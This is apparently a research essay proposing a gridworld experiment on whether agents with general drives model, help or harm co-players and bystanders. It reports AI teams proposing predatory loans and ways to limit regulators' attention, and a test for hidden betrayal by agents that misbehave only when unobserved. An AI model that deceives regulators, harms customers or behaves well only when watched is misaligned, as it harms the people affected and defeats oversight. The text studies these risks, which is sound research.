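In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. This shows that similarity is not enough for cooperation. Varied partners helped agents learn to cooperate in the experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, but this result suggests that copies of a single model may not easily provide that variety.

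Anthropic also tested whether agents would share information that others in their group needed. Each agent in a group of four had some facts that the others lacked, and the group had to combine them to find the best option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models between 17% and 36%, although a single agent given all the facts was almost always right. To succeed, an agent had to recognise that its information was new to the others, and the others had to trust that information over the apparent consensus. The test did not measure these two abilities separately, but it showed that a model can reason well alone and still do badly in a group.

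### Teams that behave worse than their members

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same models. The tasks were ten consulting jobs and two software projects, each with a business goal that conflicted with an ethical one. The teams consistently scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics.

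In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. On scales from 0 to 1, a single Opus 4.1 agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while a team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because this would be predatory, and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. The team proposed identifying customers in poor areas, offering them loans that refinanced automatically, and limiting attention from regulators.

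This comparison is better evidence of cause than the July incident, because the researchers replaced a single agent with a team and kept the task the same. But working in a team changes several things at once. Agents with narrow roles often concentrated on their own part, and no agent kept track of the ethical goal for the whole project. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but other agents ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations. So division of labour and social pressure may both have contributed.

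The gap was much smaller with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. Changing the team's structure, for example from a hierarchy to a flat organisation, made little difference. The gap was also smaller with models from other companies, but their single agents scored worse on ethics.

### Agents with nothing to do

All these agents had tasks. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying a general drive in *Is this machine playing?*, where they put language-model agents on a simulated island with no task. Thirteen agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours there with twelve blocks, a rock and a ring. The island reset every hour, but the agents could keep written notes.

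The agents built towers, climbed hills, drew pictures with the blocks and invented versions of bowling and basketball. One spelled out its name. Another found it had counted invalid catches in its juggling record, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. The researchers argue that this behaviour meets several classic criteria for play, such as self-made rules and activity for its own sake, but they do not claim that the agents enjoyed it.

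The agents also learned useful things. When the researchers later asked them to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point, they placed 10.3 on average, compared with 3.5 for agents new to the island. Six of the agents had discovered that a block flies much higher if thrown in mid-jump, which the designers had not known.

The agents had no task, but they had a file of instructions that described them as curious and easily bored, with a love of exploring. The researchers ran five more agents without this file and with a shorter prompt, but five is a small sample for judging how much the description mattered. The agents received no intrinsic reward and their networks did not change during the experiment, so they learned only through their notes.

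Each agent in the study was alone on its island, although the software allows several agents to share a world and talk to each other. The experiment therefore shows that capable agents can find varied things to do without a task, but it did not test whether they would take an interest in each other.

Cloos and colleagues erased specific knowledge from an agent's notes and tested it again. Without its notes on how to make extra blocks, one agent built two towers instead of six, while its results on three other tasks did not change significantly. If several agents shared an island, researchers could use the same method to erase what one had written about another and see whether it still cooperated. The agent might relearn some of it by observation, but its notes would be much easier to read and edit than a network's internal state.

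## Designing an experiment that tests the whole claim

Studies of trained agents have usually tested one or two of the four links at a time. A single experiment could test all four by following an agent with a general drive, starting with its incentive to predict others and ending with its effect on them. The design proposed below combines published parts, and its outcome is still unknown.

### The kitchen and its occupants

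The experiment uses Overcooked, where Mon-Williams and colleagues found that agents encoded their partners' speeds. The learning agent shares the kitchen with one co-player at a time. Each co-player follows a fixed policy and has its own speeds for preparing ingredients and serving soup. A bystander walks between goals in the next room.

The kitchen needs some changes, because otherwise a co-player's speed might make no difference to an agent that isn't rewarded for making soup. Only the co-player can open the pantry door. It opens the door when it goes in for an ingredient and closes it when it leaves, so its speed affects where the agent can go. The agent can also push boxes to clear or block a path.

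The experiment varies three things:

- The agent's reward is for soup, empowerment, novelty or learning progress, or it is a random number unrelated to anything the agent does.
- The agent trains with the same co-player throughout, or with a different one in each episode.
- The agent can tell the co-player which job to do, or it has no such influence.

This makes 20 combinations. Training each one ten times, with different random seeds, takes 200 runs. At 15 million steps per run, the length Mon-Williams and colleagues describe, the total is 3 billion steps.

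This is feasible with JaxMARL (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023), software that runs thousands of copies of an environment at once on a graphics processor. The original Overcooked runs at about 1,900 steps per second, so 3 billion steps would take 18 days. The JaxMARL version reaches 17 million steps per second with 10,000 copies, so the same number would take three minutes. Those speeds are for agents that act at random, and training takes longer, especially if the program has to estimate empowerment at every step. The bystander and the movable boxes could come from Disempower-Grid, which also uses JaxMARL.

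The way the program calculates empowerment could spoil the comparison. If it simulates futures with the co-player's real policy, the programmers have put a perfect model of the co-player into the reward. If it assumes that the co-player moves at random, as Disempower-Grid does, it may remove the agent's incentive to predict the co-player. Estimating empowerment from the agent's own record of actions and observations would be better, though less accurate.

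Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents with and without influence also differed in what they saw. To remove this difference, each agent without influence could be paired with one that has it, and the first agent's co-player could follow the orders that the second agent gave. Both agents would then see a similar mix of jobs, but only the agent with influence would control it.

### Stand-ins for the co-player

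An agent might learn about its co-player only as it would learn about a machine. Three further versions of the experiment replace the co-player with something that resembles it in some respects:

| Stand-in | What it keeps | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A recording of a co-player from another episode | Purposeful movement | Any response to the agent |
| Random moves, in the same proportions as a real co-player's | The amount of activity | Purpose and response |
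| A trolley that carries ingredients at a hidden speed | A lasting trait that affects the kitchen | Goals and beliefs |

If an agent learns as much about the recording as about the live co-player, its interest doesn't depend on a response. If a curious agent keeps watching the random moves, it has the noisy-TV problem. The trolley is the most demanding comparison. An agent that encodes the trolley's speed just as well has a useful model of its surroundings, but no special capacity for modelling agents.

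A recording can't respond to orders, so these versions make sense only for agents without influence. With varied stand-ins, five objectives and ten seeds, they add 150 runs.

### What knowing the co-player is worth

To measure the incentive in the first link, researchers would give some agents the answer. One group receives the co-player's true speeds as an extra input, and another receives the speeds of a randomly chosen co-player. The value of knowing is

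$$V = J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{random}},$$

where $J$ is the total reward that the agent earns under its own objective. If $V$ is close to zero for novelty, there is little point in asking why novelty-seeking agents failed to learn the co-player's speed. If $V$ is large and the ordinary agents still learn nothing about speed, the difficulty lies in learning and not in the incentive.

Only agents that meet many co-players need this comparison, since an agent with a single partner has no one to distinguish that partner from. It adds 200 runs, which brings the total to 550 runs, or 8.25 billion steps. The value also has to be measured separately for each objective, because bits of empowerment and bowls of soup have no common scale.

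### Finding a model in the agent's memory

To test the second link, researchers would train linear probes to read the co-player's speeds from the agent's memory. It is hard to decide how accurate a probe must be to count as evidence for the link.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in networks that process language. Their probes labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict these labels. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

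| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe scores slightly higher on the real labels, but it can memorise almost anything. Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the order. One layer of the language network gave slightly higher accuracy than another (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Comparing five objectives by raw probe accuracy could therefore rank them wrongly.

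In the kitchen, researchers would randomly assign a false speed to each co-player, rather than a label to each word, and train a probe to predict that speed from the agent's memory. If the probe predicts false speeds as accurately as true ones, the memory may distinguish individual co-players without representing speed itself. Mon-Williams and colleagues' baseline could not detect this because its probe was trained on random numbers instead of the agent's memory.

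*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that the method attributes success on random labels entirely to the probe, when the network's own state may make the labels easy to learn. One kind of probe in that paper scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. If an agent's memory clearly distinguishes its co-players, the false speeds would be easy to learn too. To address this, the probe can be tested on co-players that were absent from its training. It can't predict a new co-player's false speed, but it can predict the true one if the agent's memory represents speed on a general scale.

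A probe might also be picking up something correlated with speed, such as the number of soups served so far. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where success depended partly on the position in a chain of reasoning. It shuffles the real labels among states at the same position and trains a second probe on the result. In the kitchen, one would shuffle the co-players' speeds among moments with the same time on the clock and the same number of soups served. Any accuracy that remains after shuffling comes from the time and the soup count.

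The last comparison is with an untrained network of the same design that receives the same observations. Even a network with random weights retains traces of recent observations, and a probe may recover some of the co-player's speed from them. Agents trained on random rewards provide a second baseline, because training changed their networks but gave them nothing to learn.

If the probe passes these tests, researchers would change the speed in the agent's memory, a step that Mon-Williams and colleagues did not take. Let $w_{\text{slow}}$ and $w_{\text{fast}}$ be the probe's weights for slow and fast co-players. The altered memory is

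$$h' = h + c\,\frac{w_{\text{slow}}-w_{\text{fast}}}{\lVert w_{\text{slow}}-w_{\text{fast}}\rVert},$$

where $h$ is the original memory and $c$ is the size of the change. An agent that uses this information should start to treat a fast co-player as it treats slow ones. A change of the same size in a random direction is the control.

### Testing for false beliefs

Speed is a simple trait, and an agent could track it without modeling what its co-player sees or believes. Psychologists test for an understanding of belief with the Sally-Anne test, which works like the earlier example in which someone moves a robot's charger while the robot is away.

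*ToM2Vec* (2026) adapts this test to Overcooked by adding cupboards to the kitchen. The present experiment might keep the plates in one of two cupboards. The co-player sees the plates and goes to the pantry. In some episodes the plates are moved to the other cupboard while it is away, and in others it watches the move. The agent sees everything in both cases.

The agents can't answer questions, and a reward for correct answers would give them a new task. But researchers can train a probe on ordinary episodes to read from the agent's memory which cupboard the co-player will visit next, and then apply it to the test episodes. They could adapt a measure that Rabinowitz and colleagues used in their own false-belief test:

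$$F=\frac{p_{\text{stayed}}-p_{\text{moved}}}{p_{\text{stayed}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{stayed}}$ is the probability the probe assigns to the original cupboard when the plates stay there, and $p_{\text{moved}}$ is the probability it assigns to that same cupboard when the plates have moved. $F$ should be close to 1 if the co-player watched the move, because it will go to the new cupboard, and close to 0 if it missed the move. If $p_{\text{stayed}}=0.9$, then $F$ is 0.89 when $p_{\text{moved}}=0.1$ and 0.06 when $p_{\text{moved}}=0.85$.

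Agents can easily pass such a test through practice, as Labash and colleagues acknowledged of their own. In *Standoff*, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2024) measured how much practice matters in a more elaborate food-competition task. Two treats of different sizes go into two of five boxes and may then move, sometimes while a wall blocks the opponent's view. The network has to pick the box with the best treat that the opponent won't take. Varying the order of events and the boxes produced 47,040 different trials.

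Their networks scored at least 97% on the kinds of trial they had trained on. But networks trained on trials with no opponent and trials with a fully informed one did poorly when the opponent had missed something. *Standoff* also separates uninformed opponents, which never saw a treat, from misinformed ones, which saw it somewhere it no longer is. Only misinformed opponents have a false belief, so if a test mixes the two, an agent could appear to understand beliefs when it has only learned that some opponents haven't seen the treat.

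For the kitchen, this suggests training the agent with co-players that are sometimes uninformed and introducing misinformed ones only in the test. The agent would then have learned that co-players can miss things, but would have had no practice with false beliefs.

A later paper from the same research group bears on Cannell's idea that an AI would use its model of itself as a template for others. In *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda built a player with separate parts for what it sees, believes and chooses, and matching parts for its opponent. Using the same learned parts for itself and its opponent did not, on its own, make the player cope reliably with new situations. The networks in both papers learned from correct answers, so agents that learn from rewards might do better or worse.

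The agents should take several tests, since any one test can have an unintended solution. *Social cognition paradigms ex machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021) reviews 21 tasks, drawn from research on people and animals, that could be adapted into gridworld tests.

### Measuring help and harm

For the third link, researchers would compare how the co-player does with the trained agent and with a reference agent:

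$$\Delta R = R(\pi)-R(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $R$ is the co-player's reward, $\pi$ is the trained agent's policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference. The choice of reference matters. An agent that stands still may block a narrow kitchen, and one that acts at random may push a useful box by accident. It seems safest to use both and to speak of help only if the co-player does better than with either, and of harm only if it does worse than with either.

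*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) recommends a similar measure. Melting Pot is a collection of more than 50 multi-agent worlds, with over 250 test scenarios. Agents can train in a world for as long as their designers like, but they first meet the test co-players during the test. The main score is the trained agents' own reward. The paper also suggests measuring the unfamiliar co-players' reward, which may indicate how the agents would affect people, and how equally any benefit or harm is spread.

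Measuring reward alone can miss a loss of freedom, so the experiment would also count the states the co-player can reach. But *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* explains that someone may still be able to reach a state while losing control over whether they do, which this count would miss. If the agent alone controls a door between two rooms, the co-player can still get into both, but its own actions no longer decide when. Measuring the co-player's empowerment as well would reveal this loss of control.

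None of these measures shows that the agent's model is responsible for the help or harm. For that, researchers would scramble the co-player's traits in the agent's memory and measure the co-player's reward again:

$$M = R(\pi)-R(\pi_{\text{scrambled}}).$$

The agent's use of what it knows about the co-player helps the co-player if $M$ is positive and harms it if $M$ is negative. As before, the control is to scramble random parts of the memory.

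A further test comes from a proposal on an internet forum to train agents in games that mix cooperation and competition until they learn to make promises and betray each other. The proposal distinguishes open betrayal from hidden betrayal, which the victim doesn't notice. An agent may avoid open betrayal only because the victim could retaliate. In the kitchen, the agent could have a chance to take a plate that its co-player needs, either in front of the co-player or while the co-player is in the pantry. If the agent takes the plate only when the co-player is away, it knows something about what the co-player can see, and its good behaviour the rest of the time is little reason to trust it.

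The bystander tests the fourth link. It never cooks or opens the pantry, so the agent has little reason to care about it, but a badly placed box can block it from reaching its goals. Researchers would measure the bystander's reward and empowerment against the same two reference agents. This is only a rough proxy for whether an agent is aligned with people, because the programmers decide what the bystander wants.

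### What the outcomes would mean

| Outcome | Pattern in the results | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Has no reason to model others | Knowing the co-player's speeds adds no reward | The first link fails in this kitchen |
| Has a reason but doesn't learn | Knowing the speeds adds reward, but probes do no better than on an untrained network | The second link fails, at least with this much training |
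| Encodes others but doesn't use it | Probes succeed, but changing the encoded speed has no effect | The information is probably a by-product |
| Models others and obstructs them | Changing the encoded speed alters behaviour, and the co-player does worse | The first two links hold and the third fails |
| Helps without modelling | The co-player does better, but scrambling its traits makes no difference | Cooperation has some other cause, such as a useful habit |
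| Cooperates at a bystander's expense | The model helps the co-player, but the bystander does worse | The fourth link fails |
| Models and helps, and spares the bystander | The model helps the co-player, and the bystander does no worse | All four links hold in this kitchen |

Here is how the fourth row might look for agents that seek empowerment, meet many co-players and can give them orders. All the numbers are invented.

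| Measurement | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's empowerment when told the true speeds | 3.2 bits | 2.8 bits when told random speeds |
| Probe accuracy for fast or slow, with new co-players | 81% | 58% for an untrained network |
| Behaviour changes as predicted when the encoded speed changes | 62% of cases | 5% for random changes |
| Soups the co-player serves | 3 | 6 with an idle agent, 5 with a random one |
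| Soups after scrambling the co-player's traits | 4.5 | 3.1 after scrambling random parts of the memory |
| Goals the bystander reaches | 20 | 20 with either reference agent |

Knowing the speeds is worth 0.4 bits, and the agent has learned them and acts on them. The co-player serves at least two fewer soups with this agent than with either reference agent, and $M$ is 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, so most of the harm depends on what the agent knows. Videos might show the agent waiting until the co-player opens the pantry, then pushing a box behind the co-player so that it can't come out and close the door. The agent would need to know the co-player's speed to time this correctly. It has no reason to block the bystander, which never touches the door.

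If agents did the same to the trolley, the result would still be evidence against the hope that a general drive leads to cooperation. But it would no longer be evidence that the agents had learned anything specific to other agents.

It would be better to report every run than only the interquartile mean, which Rutherford and colleagues recommend. The interquartile mean discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. This is sensible for comparing learning methods, but if two runs out of ten produced an agent that models its co-player, the average would leave out both. Even if every run is reported, ten runs can miss an uncommon result. If one run in five produced such an agent, there would be an 11% chance of seeing none in ten.

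With 20 combinations and five measurements for each, about five of the 100 results would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. Researchers should therefore choose a few comparisons in advance, such as whether influence makes empowerment-seeking agents encode more about their co-players. The factorial design helps because half of the 200 main runs have influence and half do not, and each run also contributes to the comparisons between objectives.

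### From a small kitchen to larger systems

The experiment needs at least one environment besides the kitchen. Rutherford and colleagues cite an analysis of 75 recent papers on multi-agent learning, half of which used a single environment and another 30% only two. STORM, which is part of the same software, would be a good second environment. Its agents collect resources that determine their strategy, and when two of them interact, they receive payoffs from a table such as that of the prisoner's dilemma. This would show what agents do with a model of a co-player whose interests partly conflict with the task. *SocialJax* (2025) adds a set of fast-running social dilemmas that unfold over many steps, which it found missing from the earlier software.

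Melting Pot offers more variety but needs much more training. Agapiou and colleagues trained each agent for a billion steps, about 67 times as many as in the kitchen. Researchers can also modify its worlds. In *Exploring MARL Safety in meltingpot*, Parreño, Francis and colleagues (2024) made versions of an apple-harvesting world in which agents couldn't punish each other or had different rewards. Removing punishment would be one way to reduce the agents' influence over each other while leaving the rest of the world unchanged.

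A single clear case of a gridworld agent that models its co-player and traps it would show that a general drive does not guarantee cooperation. Success would be harder to extend to larger systems, because a more capable agent might find a way to exploit its co-player that the small one missed, or see advantages in cooperation that lie too far ahead for the small one. Finding no modelling would be even weaker evidence, because the hide-and-seek agents took over 2,000 times as many steps to reach their fourth phase as each kitchen agent would get in total.

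A trend would be more informative than a single result, so researchers could repeat a few of the combinations with larger memories, longer training and a longer planning horizon to see whether help or obstruction becomes more common. The forum proposal on betrayal also suggests making some agents much more powerful than others. If an agent cooperated with equals but obstructed weaker co-players, that would be a bad sign for people dealing with more capable machines.

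Language models could take the same tests, but only to show how they use what they already know about other agents. They can play versions of both Overcooked and Melting Pot. *ToM2Vec* trains a language model to reason about its partner. The trained model scored 0.88 on the cupboard test over 50 seeds, compared with 0.74 for the untrained model. But a simpler method without that training also scored 0.88, so the test may not distinguish well between a better model of others and better reasoning in general.

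In *EnactToM* (2026), several language models did substantially better on direct questions about what others know than on tasks that required using this knowledge. The kitchen tests should therefore focus on what a language-model agent does, and on whether its behaviour changes when researchers alter its notes about the co-player.

Even behaviour can mislead. In *Hypothetical Minds* (2024), a language-model agent played a version of rock-paper-scissors in Melting Pot against a gullible opponent, which is supposed to find out what the agent will play and counter it. In theory, the way to win is to feint and then counter the opponent's counter. The agent wasn't designed to feint, but it won anyway, because the opponent was bad at finding out what the agent was playing and often repeated the same strategy. Researchers would need to check that co-players behave as intended before concluding anything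 from an agent's success.

People could eventually replace the simulated co-player and bystander, since Overcooked is already a common test of how well AI systems work with humans. Unlike the fixed co-players, people would learn to avoid an agent that trapped them. They could also say whether they wanted the agent's help, which researchers cannot determine by counting soups or reachable squares.
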